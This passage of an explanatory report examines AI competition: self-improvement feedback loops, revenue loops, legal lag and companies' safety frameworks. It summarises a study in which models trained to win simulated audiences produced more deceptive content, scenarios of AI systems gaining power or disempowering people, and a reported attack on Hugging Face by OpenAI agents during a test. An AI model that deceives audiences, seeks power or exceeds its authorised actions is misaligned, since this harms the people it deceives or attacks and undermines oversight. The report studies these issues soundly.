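Their rough estimate of the actual rate is 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes engineers four times as productive, each point has multiplied their productivity by an average of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09. Engineers would have to be more than nine times as productive for the average gain per point to reach 15 percent.

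At 9 percent, an initial gain of 1 percent leads to another 0.6 percent, then about 0.3, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 percent. By this arithmetic, even a loop this weak would more than double the eventual value of an improvement, without causing runaway growth.

The estimate could be too high or too low. It rests on the staff's claim of a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. But it averages over more than a year, and the rate seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The paper therefore doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. It also describes a narrower possibility, in which AI gets much better at work that is easy to check, such as optimizing code, while its other abilities improve more slowly. A shortage of computing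 power for experiments could slow even that narrower progress.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also accounts for the delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research it brings. In its model, this delay, the strength of the feedback and the rising difficulty of further progress determine whether the loop is stable and how quickly its effects appear.

The loop's effect on the race depends on who benefits. In the two-team model, the leader's safety level was its lead divided by enmity, Δ/*e*. If AI research help goes mainly to the leader, its lead grows and it can take more precautions. But coming second may then be worth less, which raises enmity. If the lead and enmity both double, the safety level does not change.

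No developer has a clear lead so far. On Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, four developers were within 25 points of one another in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A 25-point lead means winning about 54 percent of the votes. These votes are weak evidence about models that companies keep for their own research, but they suggest that the public race is still close.

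Some of the people most involved in this feedback loop would like it to slow down. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at about the same time as the company published its figures.

### Sales, computing power and better models

Money creates its own loop, because a better model attracts customers and investors, who pay for the computing power used to develop the next one. Most of a developer's research computing goes to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

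The most recent revenue figures come from unnamed sources. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single source cited by Reuters (2026) (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). In late September, Axios reported that OpenAI's was nearly $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). About seven weeks earlier, The Business Times (2026) had reported that it was over $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). OpenAI may have grown that fast, or the two reports may have counted different things, so the OpenAI figures are a poor basis for calculating a growth rate.

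Investment plans are better documented because listed companies announce them. After the first quarter, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77 percent more than the year before, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Not all of that is for AI, and these companies rent much of their computing power to others.

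Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI developers' budgets depend mostly on what investors expect, because current revenue doesn't cover their spending. A developer that slows down might therefore lose funding before it loses many customers. This dependence could also break the loop, because if investors lost confidence in AI generally, every developer would have less to spend.

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the effects of the feedback loops add together. At 9 percent per index point, the research loop supplies about 0.6 of the 1 needed for self-sustaining acceleration, so money would have to supply the other 0.4. If money helps only by paying for training, and computing power grows in proportion to the budget, each extra index point would have to raise a developer's budget by about 6 percent. Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate the actual figure, and they expect the larger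 economic loops to be slower. Those loops can also meet opposition, as when local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

This loop speeds up development and also makes it more expensive for one developer to hold back alone. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. If one developer's revenue stayed flat for six months while an equal rival's grew at that rate, the rival would have about 1.7 times the revenue and could outspend it in the next round. The gap would probably be smaller in practice, because a developer that pauses training can keep selling its existing models.

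Competition for revenue can also favor some kinds of care. Stanford HAI finds that as the leading models converge, competition is shifting toward cost, reliability and performance in specific fields.

### Handing decisions to AI

Organizations that let AI make decisions may act faster and more cheaply than those that wait for a person. If so, they win business, and the others copy them or shrink. As with Alexander's rats, nobody has to choose the outcome. How quickly delegation spreads depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose companies that delegate start with a tenth of a market and grow 5 percent a year faster than the rest. They would reach half of it in about 45 years, or in about 12 if they grew 20 percent faster.

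Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, treats competition among AI systems as evolution in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires variation, inherited traits, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions because developers make many versions, build new ones from old ones, and drop those that do badly. Hendrycks expects competition to favor systems that are good at getting themselves copied and kept in use, including by deceiving people or gaining power over them.

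The main objection is that people select which AI models spread. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and people may similarly favor models that are helpful and follow instructions. This comparison is reassuring only if developers can detect unwanted traits and can afford to reject a model that has them but sells well.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, is more worried about what happens between systems. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), he imagines a "production web" of companies that gradually automate their management. They trade with one another faster than people can follow, and companies that keep people in charge lose business to them. Eventually the web uses up resources that people need to survive. Stopping any one company makes no difference because another takes over its role. Grey and Segerie include this scenario in their textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025)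 and call such risks systemic because no single AI system has to behave badly.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted this in discussion of Critch's post. He argued that AI systems that really served their owners would warn them where things were heading and help them avoid it. In his view, most of the danger in the story comes from systems that don't do what their owners want. His argument is persuasive where the owners can reach an agreement, but a warning is less useful to an owner who, like the fish farmers, knows that competitors will carry on anyway.

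In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Alexander's plantation with its coffee-picking robots is a small example of an employer that no longer needs workers. If AI does most of the work, governments can fund themselves by taxing AI companies, and citizens lose some of their power over both governments and companies. Each loss makes the next harder to resist, because rich companies with few employees can lobby governments that depend on them.

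People often keep rights and property even after they stop being economically useful. Pensioners vote, own shares and receive an income without working. A gradual change could also give voters time to respond. But pensioners live in states that still rely on working citizens, many of whom expect to become pensioners, so their example doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone's work were needed.

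There is little sign of this loop in the wider economy yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. If delegating to AI gave companies a large advantage, more executives should have reported an effect.

AI companies have gone further in delegating work to AI. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code before merging it. The company calculates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, so this delegation also improved a safeguard. But AI is now checking work done mostly by AI. At OpenAI, high-level planning remains a minimal share of what coding agents write, and people still choose the research priorities.

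### Training AI to win an audience

El and Zou (2025) use Alexander's name, Moloch, for an effect they tested in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, then measured how often the models misled them.

Models wrote pitches for electronics sold on Amazon in the sales market, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies in the election market, and posts about news articles in the social media market. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful. For each product, candidate or article, an audience of 20 characters, all played by the language model GPT-4o-mini, compared two messages, explained their thoughts and picked one. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought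 of the messages.

The experiments used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, with about 8 billion parameters each, and tested them on material they had not trained on. GPT-4o checked their output for false or misleading claims. The table gives the results for text feedback. "Deceptive" means misrepresentation of the product in sales and disinformation in the other two markets.

| Market | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Deceptive before training | Deceptive after training |
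|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts, so more than 95 percent still passed the check. Llama improved its results on social media while producing less disinformation. The rate of harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods and all five kinds of harmful content, including populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior.

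Some of the headline comparisons in El and Zou's paper combine different runs. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales gain comes from one training method and the rise in deception from the other. The election figures come from two different models, and only the social media figures come from a single run.

The counts of misleading sales pitches are also very small. Qwen's rose from about 9 to 13 out of 1,024, while its sales barely improved. El and Zou checked GPT-4o's labels against human judgments of 20 sales pitches. The labels matched the human judgments on 18, including all 10 that GPT-4o had labeled honest. Ten honest pitches are too few to rule out an error rate of a few percent, which would be as large as the effect.

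Another limit is that the audiences were simulated. For sales, at least, people reacted much as the simulation had predicted, preferring the trained Llama model's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent). This supports the gain in persuasiveness, but it doesn't show that false claims caused the gain or that buyers would keep believing them. Real customers can return a product, write a bad review or complain to a regulator, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users could penalize fabricated information.

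The results also depended on how El and Zou described the audience. When they listed members' age, income and similar facts instead of giving them life stories, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18 percent on average and populism by 19 percent. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

El and Zou compare trained models with untrained ones, but not with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from rewarding success and how much from additional training. They also don't let rival sellers respond to one another, so the study tests only the first half of the loop and not the second, in which honest sellers would lose customers and change their own models to keep up.

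Rules can interrupt this cycle. American law already prohibits deceptive sales practices, and OpenAI's systems rejected El and Zou's attempt to train one of its models on election content, though the researchers met no comparable block for sales or social media.

### AI as an aid to agreement

AI could also help competitors get out of a race by making the risks clearer, making an agreement easier to reach, or checking that they keep it. But this help is useful only to rivals who would accept some restraint, whereas the four loops can operate without anyone's consent.

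AI might help most with verifying that rivals keep their agreements. An AI inspector could examine a rival's records, report only whether they break the agreed limit, and then be erased, whereas a human inspector would remember any secrets she saw. Both sides would have to trust the inspecting model and the computers it runs on. This is still a proposal, with no record of success between rival AI developers.

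Some experimental evidence on negotiation comes from *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024), in which a language model drafted statements for groups of British participants who disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups became less divided. But the participants had much less at stake than competing companies or states, and no reason to conceal what they wanted. Competitors would also bring their own AI negotiators, and in the race experiments with language models, a single sentence about an executive's attitude to risk changed how the models played.

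Forecasting could help where rivals disagree about the danger. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al., 2024) describes a system that came close to the combined forecasts of people on prediction sites. Its average squared error was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd, and today's models are far stronger. But accuracy on questions with known answers is limited evidence that a model can estimate the risk of an unprecedented disaster. An agreed forecast also would not always favor restraint, since players in Grace's example who agree that the risk is low still do better by racing.

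Developers at least have the data that an agreement would need. Cunningham and colleagues list measures that companies could feasibly publish, such as how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. OpenAI says that it and its rivals should have to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has called for a slowdown mechanism that all sides can verify, arguing that a pause by one developer only changes who leads.

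OpenAI's records show why the choice of measure matters. In August it restricted work on Astra, then its most capable model, and the computing power allocated to models of that class for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 percent in a week. Its researchers moved much of that capacity to other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. An inspector who monitored only Astra would have seen a sharp slowdown, even though the total computing power in use changed very little.

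## Why law and ethics move more slowly than capabilities

The third step in the argument is that AI capabilities grow faster than law and ethics can respond. Lawyers made the same complaint about genetic testing and nanotechnology long before anyone talked about an AI race. Besides speeding up the technology, competition can also delay the law.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

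Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, set out the pacing problem in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). He argued that technology was speeding up while legal institutions were, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures deal with only a few issues in each session and often need a crisis before they act. American agencies must support each new regulation with so much analysis that some have almost stopped writing them. Courts follow precedent by design, and a case can take years. In the American antitrust case against Microsoft, appeal judges complained that they were assessing six-year-old conduct involving software that was by then obsolete.

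Some technologies get no rules, and others get rules based on outdated science. The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958, banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists later found that at least half of all chemicals might cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt additives with trivial risks, but courts ruled that only Congress could do that, and Congress didn't act until 1996.

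Public demand also contributes to this lag. People quickly get used to new tools and expect better ones, as the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front (2018) points out, so a politician who slows down a popular technology may lose votes at the next election.

Legislating earlier has its own difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge of Aston University, who described it in *The social control of technology* (1980). When a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology and changing it is hard. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology keeps changing form and that many of its effects appear only once it is in wide use.

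The European Union's AI Act shows how this ignorance affects legislation. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021 and organized it around what people use AI for. The draft banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and imposed strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as hiring and credit decisions. ChatGPT came out 19 months later. General-purpose models like the one behind it have no single use, so legislators had to write separate rules for them partway through negotiations.

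Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because developers revise it rapidly, its workings are opaque, and one system can spread across many sectors, where failures can cascade. Chesterman (2023) argues that governments nearly always regulate a new technology eventually, so the real question is when. He cites China, which moved sooner than cynics expected. Many people had credited its relaxed approach to personal data with helping its AI industry, yet in 2021 and 2022 it adopted laws close to European principles.

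In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic says he thinks detailed safety laws would probably have failed in 2023 or 2024, because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take. Anthropic had seen this problem in its own voluntary rules. He writes that when a company commits to a rigid list of precautions, the ones that turn out to matter little can take up 95 percent of the effort, while the list fails to address some of the biggest risks.

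Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws first. These would require developers to publish their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents, which would help legislators write narrower, binding rules. Amodei believes binding rules are now needed, mainly because Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose real cybersecurity risks. He wants qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block an unsafe model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft.

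This sequence works only if the evidence comes in while the technology is still easy to change. Amodei himself worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind. He also has a commercial interest in which rules they choose, since Anthropic would have to follow them and markets itself partly on safety. But he thinks slow law can also work against developers. Drug regulators typically take seven to eight years to approve a medicine, and he fears that they will hold back treatments that AI helps to discover.

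### Whether the growth is exponential

Amodei's title assumes exponential growth. The best-known evidence for it is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches a chosen success rate, which is 50 percent for the figures below.

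In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) later enlarged the set of tasks and fitted the trend over different periods:

| Models released | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days |

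A further update in November 2026 put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information. So the estimates range from about three months to almost seven, with faster rates for more recent periods.

The newest horizon estimates are the least certain. When METR changed its tasks in January, GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55 percent and that of one GPT-4 version fell by 57 percent, which made progress look faster although neither model had changed. Of the 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest. Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had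 solved some of the hardest tasks available, so METR could not determine the model's limit.

By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks, and The Information reported that models such as GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The longer tasks haven't solved the measurement problem, judging by the title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026).

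In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that the people METR timed were a small, biased sample. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and results that no program can score. In November, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The exponential trend is well supported for tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers, but much less so for work that requires judgment.

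The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a roughly straight line. Epoch AI finds that the best score has gone up by 14 points a year since September 2024. Another Epoch AI analysis finds that the pace changed in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering.

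Public scores may miss some recent progress. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research and found that, on Anthropic's own version of the index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models behind this acceleration were unreleased.

A straight line and an exponential curve can describe the same progress, because an index can rise by equal steps while the quantity behind it multiplies. Each 10-decibel increase, for example, means ten times the sound intensity. On METR's January figures, the time horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, or about 2.4 doublings. Epoch's index rose from 141.8 to 150.0 between the same two models, or about 3.4 points per doubling. At 14 points a year, that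 is about four doublings a year, or one every three months, which is what METR found for models since 2024. Such a close match may be partly luck because the data are rough, but Epoch AI also takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons to put them on a roughly linear scale.

Neither number measures danger, which also depends on who uses a model, what safeguards it has and how well its possible targets are protected. A model could double its time horizon by getting better at building websites without becoming much more dangerous, while a gain of a few index points could come with the ability to find flaws in the software that banks use.

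### What happens during a delay

If a quantity doubles every *d* days and a law takes *L* days, the quantity grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*).

The Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021, and gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. That is 1,929 days. With METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019, the time horizon would grow about 900-fold over such a delay. With the doubling time for models since 2023, it would grow about 27,500-fold:

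| Doubling time | Doublings in 1,929 days | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 9.8 | about 900-fold |
| 130.8 days | 14.7 | about 27,500-fold |

The second row is a projection for a law that started in 2023 and took equally long, since the faster rate doesn't apply to 2021 and 2022. Comparing individual models gives a rough check. According to Timothy B. Lee, GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, could handle tasks that took a programmer about 30 seconds. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, a 1,440-fold increase while the EU was negotiating the Act and phasing it in.

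By the same formula, halving the legislative delay reduces the growth to its square root. At the slower rate, the time horizon would then have grown 30-fold instead of 900-fold.

These figures don't measure how much more dangerous AI became or how outdated the Act was. A ban on social scoring still applies as systems become more powerful, but a list of required tests can become useless within a year. Parts of the Act also applied before August 2026. Its bans applied from February 2025, and developers of general-purpose models had duties from August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine them for violations.

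### How competition affects lawmaking

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law took effect that postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Commission had presented the amendments partly as a way to make European companies more competitive. But the technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late, so the delay is only partly evidence of competition weakening the law. The amendments also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and they did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

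In the United States, Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and much of the fight has been over whether states may pass their own. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those state laws in court. His order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

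Utah shows how this pressure works. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, introduced a bill that would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it did not pass the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Four months later Fiefia unseated a state senator, and he plans to bring the bill back.

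Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a version based mainly on notices to consumers. The privacy group EPIC says the new version drops many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

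A House draft from June 2026 would have blocked state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Fiefia responded that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as quoted by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. At the recent pace, Epoch's capabilities index would rise by 42 points over those three years, more than the 36-point difference between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, which came out more than three years apart.

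Companies also lobby against state laws, often through trade groups such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. CCIA has a stronger argument about conflicting rules. At the panel Keith covered, the group's head, Matt Schruers, described online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data needed to do so.

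State legislatures nevertheless passed 131 AI laws in 2025, out of 1,134 bills introduced, by CCIA's count. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to disclose how they manage serious risks and to report safety incidents. Amodei counts Illinois's SB 315, from 2026, as a transparency law of the same kind. These laws give outsiders more information, but they don't require developers to get a license or official approval before releasing a model.

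States do not appear to be in a race to the bottom, in which each weakens its laws for fear of losing AI companies to its neighbors. California, which has the most to lose because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there, was among the first to legislate. The pressure on Utah and Colorado came from the White House, the Justice Department and companies. Rivalry between countries still plays a part, because CCIA and the White House both argue that a light national standard would protect American leadership in AI.

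The lobbying is also evidence about whether companies are trapped. A company that would hold back if its rivals did should welcome a law that binds all of them, and Anthropic has backed several. Companies that pay a trade group to fight such laws may prefer to race, although some may object only to a different set of rules in each state.

The politics changed in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. The original version of the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, and may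 add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes, and at the end of November Trahan had published only a summary.

### Why ethics takes time

Ethics lags when people must decide how to use a technology before they have worked out which uses are acceptable. Shared norms, professional standards and public deliberation depend on experience, because people need to see real cases, disagree about them and find out which worries were justified.

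In vitro fertilization is a fairly successful example. The first baby conceived this way was born in England in 1978. In 1984, a government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in a laboratory. Parliament made that limit law in 1990. By then doctors had years of experience with the procedure, and the public had seen healthy children. By contrast, Marchant lists reproductive medicine in the United States among the technologies that developed without a comprehensive set of rules.

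In those twelve years, the basic procedure remained recognizable. But a hospital committee that spends two years deciding how far doctors may rely on an AI model will probably finish after the developer has replaced it. Some of what the committee learned will still apply, such as how often tired doctors accept a wrong suggestion. Its record of the old model's mistakes will be less useful for judging the new one, which may fail in different cases.

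Claude writes most new code at Anthropic and reviews all of it, so software engineers there already face the question of whether they may approve code that no person has read. The profession has long experience with colleagues reviewing each other's work, but little with a reviewer that may share the author's blind spots.

AI could speed up both research and ethical debate, but perhaps not equally. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests. If the result of this single test is typical, AI will speed up the work of building new systems more than the work of deciding what to do with them.

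The lag is smaller where existing norms apply directly. People don't need new ethics to condemn fraud, even when a machine writes the fraudulent letters. Public opinion isn't always slow either, as the exit poll shows. But voters can agree that a technology matters long before they agree on what to do about it.

### Existing law and adaptable rules

A common objection to the pacing problem is that courts can already deal with AI. People who suffer harm can sue for negligence, fraud or a defective product, whatever tool caused it. In the 1990s, the American judge Frank Easterbrook similarly argued that a special law for the internet would make as little sense as a "law of the horse". General law can also adapt to some degree without new legislation. Negligence depends on what care was reasonable, so as better precautions become standard, a company that ignores them is more likely to lose in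 court.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents suits this approach fairly well, because Hugging Face can afford lawyers and OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. Other cases suit it less well. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Leimeister and colleagues, 2025) disputes Easterbrook's view because AI systems are opaque, act with some autonomy and can cause harm across a whole system. A victim may be unable to show which model caused a loss, or what its developer should have done differently.

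Courts are also slow, as the Microsoft case showed, and damages are limited by what a company can pay. A developer worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of harm can pay at most a tenth of the cost, so liability gives it too little reason to be careful when the potential harm is greatest.

A second objection is that legislators can write rules that adapt. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework proposed by Anthropic. It would cover developers that use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wants these criteria reviewed at least once a year and the computing threshold eventually replaced by one based on capabilities.

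The FRONTIER Act and the Utah bill both use a threshold of 10^26 operations. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithms are getting three times as efficient each year. If that continues, a model that needs 10^26 operations to train today will need about a ninth of that in two years. If the threshold stays fixed, a developer could then train an equally capable model without the law applying to it.

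Events in 2026 showed that governments can also use the flexibility of adaptable rules to weaken them. The EU postponed its high-risk duties days before they were due, and Colorado rewrote its law during a court fight. Both governments acted quickly, so slowness wasn't the problem. Adaptable rules keep up with a technology only if the officials in charge want them to and have enough evidence and political support. Voluntary commitments, such as the White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026, are even easier to change.

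### Whether slow adoption gives institutions time

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge the idea that the gap is widening. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from adoption, which they expect to take decades. Electric motors, for example, brought large gains only after factory owners redesigned their buildings and work around them, which took about 40 years. Safety rules and the risk of serious mistakes slow adoption further in fields such as medicine. On this view, the relevant pace for law is how fast people come to rely on AI, and a doubling time measured on software tasks is a poor guide to it.

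Much of the evidence from 2026 supports them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which few executives had seen AI change their firm's productivity or employment. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than METR's trend suggests. He finds that the length of task AI could handle in OpenAI's own work at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by the models' weak results on METR's open-ended tasks.

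Other events of 2026 fit less well, because some dangers don't depend on wide adoption. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an OpenAI test, so the harm happened before any customer had decided whether to rely on them. A criminal who uses a model to find security flaws doesn't have to redesign a factory or satisfy a medical regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the remedy is better defense, and that defenders can use AI too. But when a hospital takes months to install a security update, attackers have more time to exploit the flaw.

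AI companies can also adopt their own tools much faster than other businesses do. METR concluded that AI caused most of the speedup at Anthropic, according to The Indian Express. People still directed the research. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress.

Slow adoption therefore gives institutions such as medical boards, courts and insurers time to watch AI spread through the work they oversee and set rules as problems appear. Regulators of AI developers have much less time, since an unreleased model can speed up research or attack another company before the public has heard of it.

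## What competition has done to companies' safety practices

Few laws yet limit what frontier developers may build or release, so most of their precautions come from policies they write themselves and can change. OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised these policies, and both cited rivals in their published reasons. These revisions are therefore the clearest evidence that competition has affected safety decisions.

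### Rules that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for models that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. If a model reaches the capability level OpenAI calls High, the company may release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the next level, Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

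The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework added a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires of itself. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the new version, lists the clause among the company's "targeted improvements".

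OpenAI reasons that a careless rival raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, and that OpenAI's own safeguards then prevent less harm. Suppose 100 criminals want an AI model's help with a cyberattack, and OpenAI's safeguards stop 90 of them. If a rival offers an equally capable model with no safeguards, most of the 90 can use that one. OpenAI's safeguards now prevent few attacks, but they still annoy legitimate customers by mistakenly blocking their requests.

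This reasoning is weaker if the rival's model is less capable or harder to get. It also applies poorly to the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, because each poorly controlled model adds a separate chance of an accident, whereas a criminal who has one unprotected model gains little from a second.

Under the clause, how far OpenAI may lower its safeguards depends on the least careful capable developer. Suppose safeguards were rated from 0 to 10. If OpenAI were at 8 and a rival released a dangerous model at 3, OpenAI could drop to just above 3, provided it judged that overall risk would barely change. If the rival then fell to 1, OpenAI could drop again. But OpenAI could not lower its safeguards first, and if every developer had the same clause and similar safeguards, none of them would be allowed to go first.

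Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the competitor clause and to OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation. OpenAI said it dropped the requirement because persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm, a reason unrelated to competition. The competitor clause allows OpenAI to lower safeguards, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has lowered any. OpenAI's leaders decide whether to use the clause, on the advice of an internal safety group. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

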